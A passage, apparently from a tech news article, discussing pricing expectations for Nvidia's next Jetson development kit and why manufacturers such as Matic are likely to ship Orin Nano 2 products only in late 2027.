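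Hobbyists may be disappointed whatever Nvidia decides. One commenter on ServeTheHome's article wanted a new development system for $100 to $200, roughly what the first Jetson Nano kit cost. Nvidia's cheapest current kit is $399.

Matic has promised to ship the module as soon as it is available, but that may also take longer than it sounds. Nvidia has announced the kit and the module for the same six months, so a company without early samples can't start testing before then. It would have to test the module with its own software, cameras and battery, and probably change its cooling to use the 40-watt mode. Most manufacturers are therefore more likely to release their first Orin Nano 2 products in late 2027 than in the spring.
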